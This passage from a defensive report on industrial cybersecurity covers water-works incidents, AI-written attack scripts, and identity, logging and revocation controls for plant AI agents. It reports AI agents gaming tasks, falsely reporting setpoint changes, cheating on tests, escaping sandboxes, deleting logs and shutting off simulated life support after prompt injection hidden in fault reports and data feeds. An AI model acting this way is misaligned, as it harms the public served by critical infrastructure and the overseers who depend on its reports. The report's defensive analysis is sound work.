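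| Oldsmar, Florida, 2021 (disputed) | Remote-access software on a plant computer, reportedly with a shared password | The dose of sodium hydroxide, which makes water less acidic | Setpoint briefly raised from 100 to 11,100 parts per million; no harm to customers | The operator saw the change and reversed it |
| Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, 2023 | An internet-exposed controller, probably with its default password | Equipment at one pumping station | No major disruption | Staff switched to manual operation |
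| Bremanger, Norway, 2025 | An internet-connected control panel, probably with a weak password | A valve at a dam | Valve fully open for about four hours, releasing roughly 500 extra litres a second | The river could carry far more water than that |

The Aliquippa intruders belonged to CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard that attacked the same Israeli brand of controller in several countries (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Starting in November 2023, the group compromised at least 75 of these controllers, according to an article reposted on longform.social.

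In February 2021, the local sheriff announced that an intruder had changed the chemical dose at Oldsmar's water treatment plant. Two years later, the former city manager said an employee had probably done it by mistake, and the FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. The case is therefore poor evidence about attackers, but it still shows that one person at a screen could order more than a hundred times the normal dose.

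Attacks can be hard to tell apart from faults and mistakes. Staff at Petro Rabigh and the smaller Polish plant mistook an attack for a fault, and officials at Oldsmar may have mistaken an employee's error for an attack. An intruder with a valid login leaves much the same records as an employee who makes a mistake. If several people share that login, investigators can't tell from the records which employee to ask.

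### Physical effects, lost control and reconnaissance

News coverage tends to put all such incidents under the word "attack", although their outcomes differ a great deal.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Physical process or service disrupted | Ukraine; Petro Rabigh; the smaller Polish heat plant; Maroochy Shire; Bremanger; some American waterworks in July 2026 |
| Operators lost remote control, but the service continued | Polish wind and solar farms; two New Jersey utilities; Aliquippa |
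| Data stolen or destroyed | The larger Polish heat plant; the Polish manufacturer |
| Reconnaissance and preparation | The 2026 campaign against Siemens controllers, described below |
| Disputed | Oldsmar |

None of the incidents in the table is known to have injured anyone, and in the three main cases, the longest confirmed power cut to customers lasted about six hours. Disruption to the companies lasted longer, with the refinery losing 17 days of operation over two shutdowns.

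Reconnaissance does no harm by itself, but it came before the harm in each of the three main cases. The intruders explored the smaller Polish heat plant for about a week before shutting it down. In Ukraine, the attackers may have had six months or more. Defenders can use that time to notice an account behaving strangely, so they have less chance of doing so when it is shorter. Stolen documents can also shorten it, and the Polish intruders searched company email and shared files for material on SCADA and on the modernisation of control networks.

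### How AI has changed the attackers' pace

In August 2026, five US agencies warned that intruders were using AI to write scripts against Siemens controllers. The intruders find exposed controllers through internet scanning services, then use AI to turn public information about the controllers' weaknesses into scripts that can read and change their memory and programs. They disguise the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. Weak identity checks also help the intruders, because some of the exposed controllers have default credentials or almost no authentication. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) states that AI has dramatically reduced the expertise and time that such scripts require.

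The agencies give no timings to support this, so the size of the change is unknown. Its direction is easy to believe, because Triton's makers needed detailed knowledge of one rare controller and still left bugs in their software. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, quotes Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security: "The barrier that used to be expertise is now time". Proctor sells a remedy for the problem, but the agencies make the same point.

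The agencies judge that the intruders are probably exploring their targets and preparing for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, also describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The July waterworks incidents had physical effects, and some involved Siemens controllers, but no agency has publicly tied those effects to AI-written scripts.

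By December the warnings concerned AI that runs much of an intrusion itself. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide. "Super intelligence" is the FBI's name for the AI tools involved. It lists signs of such an attack, including faster decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and the use of newly discovered credentials.

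That last sign matters most for identity security. An automated intruder that finds a password in a file can try it at once and use it to find the next, while a human may take hours or days to work out what it opens. If the identity administrator at the water works learns of a stolen password in the morning and disables the account after lunch, the intruder may already hold three others. The FBI therefore recommends that systems revoke compromised credentials automatically and let people review the decision afterwards. In a control room, automatic revocation again risks locking out the operator on duty.

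The FBI also reports that attackers are taking over service accounts and the tokens that programs use to log in, because activity under these credentials blends into normal operations. The optimiser's account would suit such an intruder, since it writes new doses all day and nobody expects a person behind it. The technical signs in the notice mostly concern websites, cloud services and company logins, and the intrusions it describes run from reconnaissance to data theft. They show that attackers get in faster, but provide little evidence of what attackers can then do to a physical process.

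AI does not always help the attacker. At the Polish manufacturer, a language model had probably written one function in the data-destroying script. The function was apparently meant to save time by overwriting only part of each file, but CERT Polska found it significantly slower than overwriting the whole file.

### How common weak accounts are

Investigators closely examined the attacked Polish farms, a small sample of at least 30. All of them had a VPN open to the internet without a second factor, and all had default passwords on the devices that connect older equipment to the network. The share of all Polish farms with these weaknesses is presumably lower, because the sample includes only farms that were successfully attacked. CERT Polska also asked several organisations about their private mobile networks and found that the setting that let any device contact any other was common, though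 it gave no percentage.

American figures cover more sites in less detail. In May 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated basic requirements of the drinking-water law. Some had never changed default passwords, and some used one login for all staff. The 70% covers every kind of violation, including incomplete risk assessments, so it doesn't measure how many systems had bad passwords. A separate investigation by the EPA's inspector general that year found vulnerabilities at hundreds of water utilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

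Internet exposure is easier to count because a scanner can detect it from outside. One security firm found 5,219 Rockwell Automation controllers reachable from the internet, 75% of them in the United States, according to Briefly's *Iran-linked hackers disrupt operations at US critical infrastructure sites*, a 2026 news summary. Such a scan doesn't show how many of those controllers would accept a default password. It would also miss the Polish heat plant's controller, which was on a private network.

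### Attacks through an operator's own AI

In the incidents above, intruders acted on the plant through accounts, workstations, modems and controllers. No investigator describes anyone steering the operator's own AI system toward an unsafe physical action, so the evidence for that danger still comes from experiments, such as the simulations of altered objectives and false sensor readings in the previous section.

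The lack of such a case among these incidents is only mildly reassuring. Few plants let AI choose setpoints, so intruders have had few chances. Staff at two sites also failed to recognise an attack that had stopped the whole process, and a slightly lowered chlorine dose would be much harder to identify as an attack. The FBI already treats the misdirection of company AI as a practical risk. Its December notice warns of prompt injection through emails, invoices or customer tickets, and recommends that internal AI tools that read such material be unable to change system settings unless a person has checked the action.

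## How AI agents misuse the authority they are given

The maintenance agent at the water works can write to only one setting, the sensor scaling, but that is enough to change the chlorine dose. Suppose the agent's account halves the scaling for the sensor that measures chlorine demand, the amount of chlorine that dirt and germs use up. The true demand is 0.50 mg/L, but the optimiser receives 0.25 mg/L and cuts the dose from 0.95 to 0.70 mg/L, which is still well inside the permitted range. The optimiser still calculates that 0.45 mg/L of chlorine is left in the water, but the actual amount is 0.20 mg/L.

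This could happen in four ways. Someone could steal the agent's credential, a user could get the agent to do something that user is not authorised to do, an outsider could hide instructions in a document the agent reads, or the agent could make the change on its own, through error or by taking its task too literally. In every case, the log would show the maintenance agent changing the scaling and the optimiser's service account setting the new dose, so investigators would need other records to find out what had happened.

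### Four routes to the same change

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, warns that attackers can steal an agent's secret keys or tokens when organisations leave them unchanged, share them between agents or protect them poorly. At the water works, an attacker with a stolen key or token could send the scaling change from a laptop without the agent's AI model running. The main clue would be that the agent's task history showed no job at that time.

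A confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them. Suppose a plant lets a vendor's technicians see sensor readings but not change how they are scaled. If the technicians can also question the plant's maintenance agent about faults, one of them can ask it to halve the scaling. The control system accepts the change because the agent is allowed to make it, and receives no information about who asked. The technician's name appears only in the conversation with the agent, if that was saved. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar case in which a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because the agent acted under its own identity.

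Prompt injection doesn't require an account, because the instructions are hidden in material that the agent reads. At the water works, an outside contractor could add a line to a fault report telling the agent to change the scaling. When the shift operator asks for a summary of the week's reports, the agent writes it and also changes the scaling. This can work because a language model receives the operator's request and the contractor's report as one run of text, with no dependable boundary between instructions and information. The agent violates a principle stated in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), that text may inform a decision without giving its author any authority over it. Investigators would have to read the fault report to find the cause.

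Power grids have the same weakness. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) gives the example of a tampered work order containing an instruction for an agent to disconnect a heavily loaded power line to clear a diagnostic code. The resulting command would pass a format check, yet it could overload other lines or cut off part of the network. Equipment descriptions, vendor documents, repair tickets and alarm notes could all carry such instructions. In Rafy's simulation, 84% of the commands proposed under attack were unsafe, but Rafy set that rate in advance, so it doesn't measure how often real models follow such instructions.

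An agent can exceed its authority without any outsider's involvement. Suppose the operator tells the agent to stop a recurring alarm about high chlorine demand. The agent halves the scaling, which stops the alarm, and reports the job as done. This is specification gaming, which means meeting the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) used the term for a real case that ABC News reported in August, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. Zhou and Zhang point out that completing a task does not show that an agent stayed within its authority.

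Agents also make ordinary mistakes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, list several from engineering work, such as reading millimetres as metres, or saving a design file without changing the required dimension. In the second case the software reports success because the save succeeded. A maintenance agent could likewise report that it had corrected a scaling value when the data-transfer program never loaded the new value.

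### The update agent and the firewall logs

The Five Eyes guide gives an example that separates an agent's judgement from its permissions. An organisation uses an agent to install security patches and lets it write anywhere in its computers' file systems. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch everywhere and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, which investigators might have needed to trace an intrusion.

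An administrator who was short of disk space could send exactly the same request in good faith. A more cautious agent might have questioned it, but the agent would still have to guess the sender's motive, and sooner or later it would guess wrong.

The agent had permission to delete firewall logs, although installing patches doesn't require it, and no system checked whether the person asking was allowed to delete them. If the organisation had closed either gap, the logs would have survived however the agent interpreted the request. Similarly, at the water works, an agent that could only propose a new scaling value could not have changed the dose by itself.

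### Experiments in simulated plants and a real one

Only a few published experiments seem to have put language-model agents in control of industrial equipment, and nearly all used simulators. The experiments differ in what the agents could do and who was trying to mislead them, so their rates can't be averaged.

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) simulated a local power grid with 26 solar installations. An AI agent had to decide whether groups of them could export more power without pushing the voltage above its limit. In some cases, an attacker had falsified the installations' readings to make unsafe requests look safe. The agent could also read customers' electricity meters, which the attacker did not control, but it did not have to. In other cases, there was no attacker, but the grid's records assigned an installation to the wrong phase (one of the three circuits in the supply).

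Xia ran 1,500 episodes in November 2026 with three of Anthropic's Claude models. The table shows how many unsafe requests ended with the voltage over its limit when there was no outside safety check.

| Condition | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False readings | 0 of 58 | 0 of 58 | 0 of 58 |
| False readings and a note that no verification was required | 2 of 29 | 1 of 29 | 0 of 29 |
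| Wrong records, no attacker | 4 of 23 | 1 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
| Wrong records, with a checking procedure in the agent's instructions | 1 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 2 of 23 |

The agents did well in the first row. They usually consulted the meters without being told to and noticed the discrepancy, while a simple script that trusted the falsified readings approved all these unsafe requests. The second row shows how easily a voluntary check can fail. After reading the note, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading any meters. Sonnet read twelve meters before approving one, but not the ones where the voltage was likely to rise most.

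Giving the agents a written checking procedure did not clearly help with the wrong records. The three models together committed five violations without the procedure and seven with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The approvals behind those seven violations had passed the checks as written, because rules simple enough to put in an agent's instructions were coarser than a proper statistical test. The agents were also cautious when everything was in order, releasing only 68% to 76% of the solar power they could safely have released.

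The largest effect of prompt injection comes from a simulated lunar habitat. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) put agents in charge of life support, with a standing instruction to keep the four crew members alive. After six routine shifts, hostile text began to arrive with the data the agents had to read. Habdank ran 893 episodes with eleven model versions and kept 720 after technical checks. In 35 of those 720, the whole simulated crew died while the agent kept life support switched off.

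The results depended heavily on how much the agents trusted the channel. When their standing instructions described it as the official source of their assignments, agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 switched off life support in 16 of 17 episodes, and agents running SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 did so in all 6. When the same text arrived as a message from a peer, the Grok agents did so in none of 6 episodes. Agents running Claude Sonnet 5 never switched off life support in 13 episodes. Habdank had picked the texts because they worked in earlier trials, so the rates describe effective attacks rather than typical ones.

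A filter that looks for dangerous commands would have missed most of these attacks. The main attack led to a shutdown in 90 episodes, and in 70 of them the agent switched off equipment before the text had named any equipment. In half of the 90 episodes, the agent turned life support back on at least once, and sometimes it then switched it off again.

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a nuclear control room staffed by five agents in different roles, which all use the same model in any one run. It replayed 149 recorded attacks against each of four fairly small models. Depending on the model, 8.7% to 12.1% of the attacks ended with the loss of one of the simulated plant's six critical safety functions. Fifty attacks succeeded against at least one model, but none succeeded against all four.

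Lee and colleagues also tested ten added safeguards in a separate set of 574 trials per model. The safeguards cut the rate of successful attacks on GPT-5.4-mini from 27.1% to 20.2%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate was 36.4% without them and 38.5% with them. A plausible reason for the difference is that the safeguards acted on clearly structured requests, while Haiku more often put harmful actions into ordinary prose. A plant that changed the model behind its agents would therefore need to retest its safeguards.

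Only one of these trials used real equipment, and it had no attacker. In *Narrow and Deep*, agents ran an air-handling plant for 14 sessions and reached the target range in 12. They sent 61 commands to the software that enforced the limits, and it refused 25. Fifteen of the refused commands were for a setpoint that the agent was not allowed to change in that session. The researchers had not told the agents which setpoint was allowed, so this was hardly disobedience. Most of the fifteen were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's guidance recommends adjusting together with another setpoint. An agent will try whatever it knows could help it reach its goal, and without the limits those commands would have reached the controller.

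The agents were less reliable at reporting their actions than at controlling the plant. In at least four of the 14 sessions, they described setpoint changes that they had never made. One agent sent no command for more than three hours while reporting five changes, four of them with values it had supposedly read back from the plant. If an investigator at the water works asked the maintenance agent why it had edited the scaling, the agent could give a fluent but entirely false answer. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also found that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it.

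Agents that write controller programs, like the Siemens product, have had less independent testing. Wang and colleagues recorded no hazardous changes in 29 cases with a prototype for checking engineering agents. They stress that this result measures whether the prototype followed its specification and is not a safety rate.

### Overstepping rates in general agent tests

Industrial tests of AI agents are so few that the most recent cheating rates come from general tests unrelated to industrial plants. The December 2026 *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The full range is wider. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8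 Flash.

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. This would be a risk in a plant whose maintenance and engineering agents read each other's work.

Cheating and exceeding one's authority overlap but are different. An agent that fakes a test result may have stayed within its permissions, while one that borrows an administrator's password to do an honest job has exceeded them. Evidence of agents exceeding their authority is patchier than evidence of cheating. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that a British evaluation had found agents taking unauthorised actions online. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks,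 2026), published the same month, described agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that had escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other firms.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints from users about agents misbehaving in everyday use. About 17.2% of the complaints describe destructive actions, 6.6% unauthorised access and 1.4% misuse of credentials. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the percentages can't be turned into failure rates because the number of tasks that went well is unknown.

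### What better models would change

People often argue that AI agents will misuse their authority less as models improve, and there is good evidence for part of this claim. GPT-5.6 switched off life support in 16 of 17 episodes. Under the same conditions, its successor, GPT-6, did so in 1 of 33 and restored it on the next shift.

Lower rates would matter at the water works too. Suppose the maintenance agent handles ten jobs a day, or 3,650 a year. If it cheated at Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0%, the staff would face 292 bad jobs a year. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8%, they would face about 29. A small engineering team could investigate one bad job every twelve or thirteen days, but it could not keep up with four every five days. The real numbers could be quite different, because nobody has measured these models on water-treatment maintenance.

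The evidence for this improvement also has limits. Habdank tested GPT-6 only with attacks chosen because they had worked against GPT-5.6, so an attacker who adapted to the new model might do better. Grok 4.7 was no safer than Grok 4.6 on the trusted channel, where both shut down life support every time. Lee and colleagues found that different models were vulnerable to largely different attacks, so a replacement with a lower overall failure rate could still fail against attacks that the old model resisted.

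It is also uncertain how well behaviour in a simulator predicts behaviour in a plant. Grok 4.7 described the habitat as a simulation in 54 of 72 episodes before any attack arrived. All six of its agents on the trusted channel still cut life support, so recognising the simulation did not make them safer. However, a model that recognises a test might behave differently elsewhere. GPT-5.6 returned no record of its reasoning, so nobody can tell whether a similar change explains GPT-6's better score.

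None of these gains protect against a stolen credential, because the thief bypasses the model. A thief with the maintenance agent's credential could still halve the scaling even if the agent's model were perfect. Better models could increase the damage a thief can do, if managers respond to a good safety record by giving agents wider permissions.

Instructions from an authorised person are a subtler problem. Suppose the works lets its controls engineer direct the maintenance agent, and a message from the engineer's account asks it to halve the scaling. If the engineer has just fitted a sensor that gives twice the signal, the change is necessary. If there is no new sensor, the same change lowers the chlorine, whether the engineer is malicious, mistaken or the victim of a stolen password. The harmful request and the proper one have identical wording, whereas GPT-6 could refuse to cut off life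 support because the harm was plain from the request.

A more capable agent could look for evidence before acting. It might check the purchase records for a new sensor or compare the readings with a laboratory sample, much as the agents in Xia's grid consulted the meters. These checks are probably the most useful benefit of a better model, and they work as long as the evidence is independent of whatever has gone wrong. But an intruder who can use the engineer's account may also be able to edit the purchase records.

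Careful checking does not help when the evidence is bad. In a further experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet a ready-made safety checker. When it was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in 100%, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Nearly all the violations came from actions that the checker had approved, mostly because it relied on the same mistaken records. A supervisor asked to approve the scaling change would have the same problem if they saw only the agent's own summary.

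## Proving who is acting, recording it and withdrawing access

When the water works hires a controls engineer, the identity administrator enrols her by checking her documents, creating a record in her name, attaching permissions to it and giving her a credential. While she works there, the plant's systems should recognise her and log what she changes. When she leaves, somebody has to withdraw her permissions and credential. Devices, programs and AI agents need the same treatment, but much industrial equipment can't distinguish one sender from another.

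### Why controllers obey any well-formed command

Modbus, a set of rules for messages between industrial devices, dates from 1979 and is still widely used. A Modbus message that changes a setpoint contains the device's address, a code for "write", a memory location and the new value. It has no field for the sender's name or for proof of it. The controller checks that the message arrived intact and then carries it out. This was reasonable when the wires ran inside one locked building, where anyone who could reach them could also turn the valves by hand. Companies have since connected those wires to office networks and modems, but CISA reports that most OT networks still run without authentication or encryption.

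Several industrial protocols now have secure versions. According to CISA, plants often leave the security features off because equipment is then easier to connect and older devices keep working. Control equipment lasts for decades, so a plant that buys a secure controller today may have to run it in insecure mode for years.

Control rooms share logins for equally practical reasons. Some equipment supports only one account. On other equipment, an operator who starts her shift during an alarm won't want to log a colleague out and wait for the screen to reload, so the screen stays logged in as "operator" around the clock. CISA accepts that operators may have to share privileged accounts on existing systems. To contain the risk, it suggests physical controls and procedures for when employees leave. A badge reader on the control-room door and a shift roster can narrow down who made a change to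 two or three people, but only if the command came from inside the room.

Encryption would keep outsiders from reading or forging messages, but it can also stop a plant. Devices that encrypt their traffic often rely on certificates, small files in which a trusted authority vouches that a key belongs to a named device. Each certificate has an expiry date. If the flow meter's certificate expires at midnight on a Saturday, the dosing controller may refuse the connection and, without a flow reading, be unable to set the pump's speed. Encryption also adds a delay, which matters for fast-acting equipment.

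CISA therefore puts signing ahead of encryption. A signed message stays readable and carries a code that shows who sent it and that nobody altered it on the way. If the certificate behind the signature expires, the controller can still read the flow, but this doesn't help if engineers have set it to discard messages with expired signatures. Setting it to accept them would let a thief with an old, discarded key send false readings. One compromise is for the controller to accept readings with expired signatures and raise an alarm, but refuse commands that have them. CISA still recommends encryption for traffic that enters or leaves the control network, such as vendor connections and telecom lines between sites.

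### How staff and vendors log in

Where the controllers can't check anyone, the plant can put a check in front of them. A vendor's technician who needs to repair the optimiser from her own office would go through these steps:

1. She connects to a jump host, a hardened computer in a buffer zone between the office and control networks. The firewall allows no other remote route in.
2. The jump host requires multifactor authentication (MFA), here a password and a code from a device she carries. It checks her answers against a directory (a database of accounts) that belongs to the control network alone.
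3. It confirms that the works has opened a maintenance window for her, say from 2 p.m. to 4 p.m.
4. A credential vault, a program that stores passwords, enters the optimiser's administrator password for her, so she never sees it. The vault changes the password after the session.
5. The jump host records the session and sends the recording to storage outside the control network, over a link that carries nothing back.

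CISA strongly recommends jump hosts because they add user authentication to old networks without changing the controllers. A plant that can manage multi-factor authentication in only one place should put it on the jump host. For staff on site, the second factor is often physical access, since a control-room password is little use to someone who can't enter the room.

The separate directory protects the plant from attackers who steal office credentials. CISA describes how groups such as Volt Typhoon, which the US government links to China, steal credentials from a company's Active Directory. If the office and the plant share that directory, or if one's directory trusts the other's, the stolen credentials may work in both. Separate directories are less convenient, because staff need two accounts and the administrator has to remember to close both.

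A vault with a weak login can do harm, because one stolen login then opens everything in it, much as happened at the larger Polish heat plant. The protection comes from requiring a second factor, limiting access to a maintenance window and changing the password. A site that buys a vault without these measures has mostly made an attacker's work easier.

None of these steps helps if there is another way in. The forgotten cellular links in Poland and at American waterworks would have bypassed even the best jump host. An intruder who gets through the jump host with valid credentials is also hard to detect. CISA notes that monitors inside the control network typically don't detect misuse of remote access until the intruder sends malicious commands. The session recording is therefore the earliest evidence, provided somebody watches it.

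### Certificates and signed commands for devices

A device enrols much as a person does. It generates a private key that never leaves the device, and the plant's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the matching public key to the device's name. Simpler schemes give both ends of a connection the same secret key.

DNP3, a protocol common in electricity and water utilities, has a secure version of the simpler kind, known as SAv5. For example, when the supervisory system orders the dosing controller to raise the dose to 1.1 mg/L, the controller sends back a random number before acting. The supervisory system uses that number, the command and a secret key to calculate a short code, which it returns. The controller does the same calculation with its own copy of the key and changes the dose only if the two codes match. An intruder who alters 1.1 to 2.0 on the way can't produce a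 matching code without the key, and replaying yesterday's exchange fails because today's random number is different. Engineers can give each user a separate key, so that the controller can tell the shift operator from the controls engineer. SAv5 doesn't encrypt the messages, so anyone who intercepts them can read them.

Both ends hold the same key, so the controller can use the code to check that a message is authentic, but an investigator can't use it to prove which end made it. A digital signature can prove who sent the message because only the sender holds the private key.

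For controllers that don't support this, CISA's next best option is a pair of gateways that wrap the old protocol in an encrypted tunnel. The connection between the gateway and the controller is still unprotected, so anyone who plugs into it can send commands.

A valid signature also doesn't show that a message is sensible. A sensor with a dirty probe can send a wrong reading with a valid signature. If someone has reduced the weight in the optimiser's objective, the order for 0.50 mg/L still arrives with a valid code from the right account.

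### An identity for the AI agent

The quickest way to connect an AI agent is to give it a user's login. Fisher and Galluzzo warn in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that this has become common and lets the agent impersonate the user with all the user's permissions. Another shortcut is an API key, a long-lived password for programs. Anyone who copies the key can use it, and people often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

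The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that developers give each agent a separate identity with its own keys. At the water works, the identity administrator would record the maintenance agent in a registry, along with its public key, its role and the staff member responsible for it. Every system would refuse an agent whose key was not in the registry.

When the shift operator asks the agent to investigate an alarm, the agent uses its key to request a token for the job. The token names the operator as the person who asked and the agent as the one acting. It permits the agent to read the sensor scaling, works only with the data-transfer program and expires after ten minutes. Before the agent presents the token, it and the data-transfer program check each other's certificates (mutual authentication), so an impostor cannot fool either one.

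Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it. A standard called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) ties the token to the agent's private key and requires the agent to sign every request with that key, so a thief who finds the token in a log can't use it. Someone who controls the computer the agent runs on can still use the token, at least until the plant disconnects that computer.

The confused-deputy attack becomes harder when the token names both the agent and the person using it. If a vendor's technician asks the agent to halve the scaling, the data-transfer program can check her permissions as well as the agent's. This check does not stop prompt injection. When the agent follows an instruction hidden in a fault report, the token correctly names the agent and the operator who asked for a summary, so the operator may look responsible for a change she never requested.

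### Agent identity standards in late 2026

Many of the parts already exist, including OAuth 2.0, which issues tokens with limited permissions, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. Agreement on how to combine them for agents is still some way off. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper from February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry basic questions: what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to tie its actions to a person's approval. They received more than 600 formal responses. According to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk on 10 November, the project that is to demonstrate a working example was still at the planning stage. NIST had meanwhile moved on to principles, with *Design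 Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) on 27 October.

Guidance on tokens is further along. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that the guidelines cover how government agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens.

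Agent identity came up repeatedly at the November meeting in San Francisco of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) lists discussions in the group responsible for OAuth, in the WIMSE group, which works on identities for programs spread over several systems, and in a session on tracing delegation between agents. Flanagan regards most of the problems as decades old and asks what identifying an agent reveals about the person behind it. At a water works that person is an employee on duty, so privacy is a smaller obstacle than it would be for a shopping assistant.

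The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose standards underlie many website logins, told NIST in March that the identity systems that agents depend on were still maturing, and that users and agents expected finer control than companies had put in place. Its own AuthZEN standard gives programs a common way to check with a central service whether to allow a request. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, would carry the original request along a chain of agents and narrow the permissions at each step.

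These methods are all office technology. Booth and colleagues propose to start with agents that manage calendars, analyse security data or deploy software. A waterworks could use the same methods as far as its jump host or gateway, but many of the controllers beyond that point would still accept any well-formed command.

### Records that tell the agent from its user

Suppose an investigator finds that the sensor scaling halved at 2:14 a.m. If the maintenance agent had been running under the shift operator's login, the log would show the operator's name and the investigator would start with the wrong suspect. Kotz's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* describes two industry coalitions' request for records that separate what a person intended from what an agent did. A useful record of this change might look as follows.

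| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Person | The shift operator, by name |
| Agent | Maintenance agent, with the versions of its model and instructions |
| Request | Summarise this week's fault reports |
| Material read | Eight fault reports, with a stored copy of each |
| Action | Sensor scaling changed from 1.0 to 0.5 |
| Approval | None |
| Result | 0.5, as read back from the data-transfer program |

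The operator asked for a summary, but a setting was changed instead, so the investigator would search the eight reports for a hidden instruction. If someone had used a stolen credential, the request and the material would be missing. If a technician had misused the agent, her name would be in the first row.

The agent shouldn't write this record itself. In the air-handling experiment, agents described setpoint changes they had never made. The data-transfer program can log the agent's actions, and the software that passes documents to the agent can log what it reads. The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to deny agents write access to logs and to hold any request to delete log entries until a person has reviewed it. Keeping a copy of the record outside the control network also protects against accidents, such as the loss of the controllers' logs at the smaller Polish heat plant.

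Few utilities appear to keep such records. One expert told Wilden in October 2026 that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's estimate, but it fits CISA's observation that OT equipment often logs very little. Agents' logs, by contrast, are huge and repetitive, according to the Australian Signals Directorate, so important entries are hard to find.

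The EE Power commentary *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need to Prove* argues that regulators should demand a tamper-proof record tracing every AI action that changes the state of the grid to a human decision or a human-approved procedure. Tracing actions to an approved procedure suits optimisers, because a log can tie each dose to an approved model version, objective and range.

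### How quickly a plant has to withdraw access

Revocation, the withdrawal of an identity's credentials or permissions, prevents harm only if

detection time + decision time + revocation time + process recovery time < time to harm.

Response time starts with the harmful change. Staff first have to notice the change, then decide that an account is responsible and cut that account off. They also need time to repair the process, because cutting off the account does not restart a pump or restore a setpoint.

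If an intruder stops treatment at the water works, a full tank will still supply water for four hours. The times below are illustrative and in minutes.

| Situation | Detect | Decide | Revoke | Recover | Total | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tank, average demand | 10 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 140 | 240 |
| Full tank, demand 50% above average | 10 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 140 | 160 |
| Full tank, average demand, staff suspect a mechanical fault for two hours | 10 | 150 | 10 | 90 | 260 | 240 |

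The works has a comfortable margin on an ordinary day and 20 minutes on a hot one. If the tank were only half full on the hot day, the works would have 80 minutes, which would not be enough. The last row is the most realistic worry, since staff at Petro Rabigh and the smaller Polish plant both mistook an attack for a fault. CISA advises plants to agree in advance when to disconnect a system and who may order it, and to test the plan at least once a year. Agreeing in advance makes the decision faster.

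A wrong dose gives less warning than a stopped pump. If someone alters the objective so that the dose falls to 0.50 mg/L, the water entering the tank has no chlorine left. If the tank mixes thoroughly and no chlorine decays in it, the residual falls from 0.45 mg/L as 0.45·e^(−t/4), with t in hours, and reaches 0.2 mg/L, a common minimum for water leaving a works, after about three and a quarter hours. If the only alarm is at the tank's outlet and is set to 0.2 mg/L, it leaves no time to respond before the residual reaches that minimum. An alarm at the inlet could sound within minutes.

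Revoking access after an alert cannot stop an intruder from opening the first circuit breaker, because a breaker typically opens within a tenth of a second of the command, before anyone could read the alert. Revocation can still protect the other breakers if the intruder opens them one by one, as a person using a mouse would. A script might send the commands too quickly for that, so the protection has to act before a command reaches the equipment.

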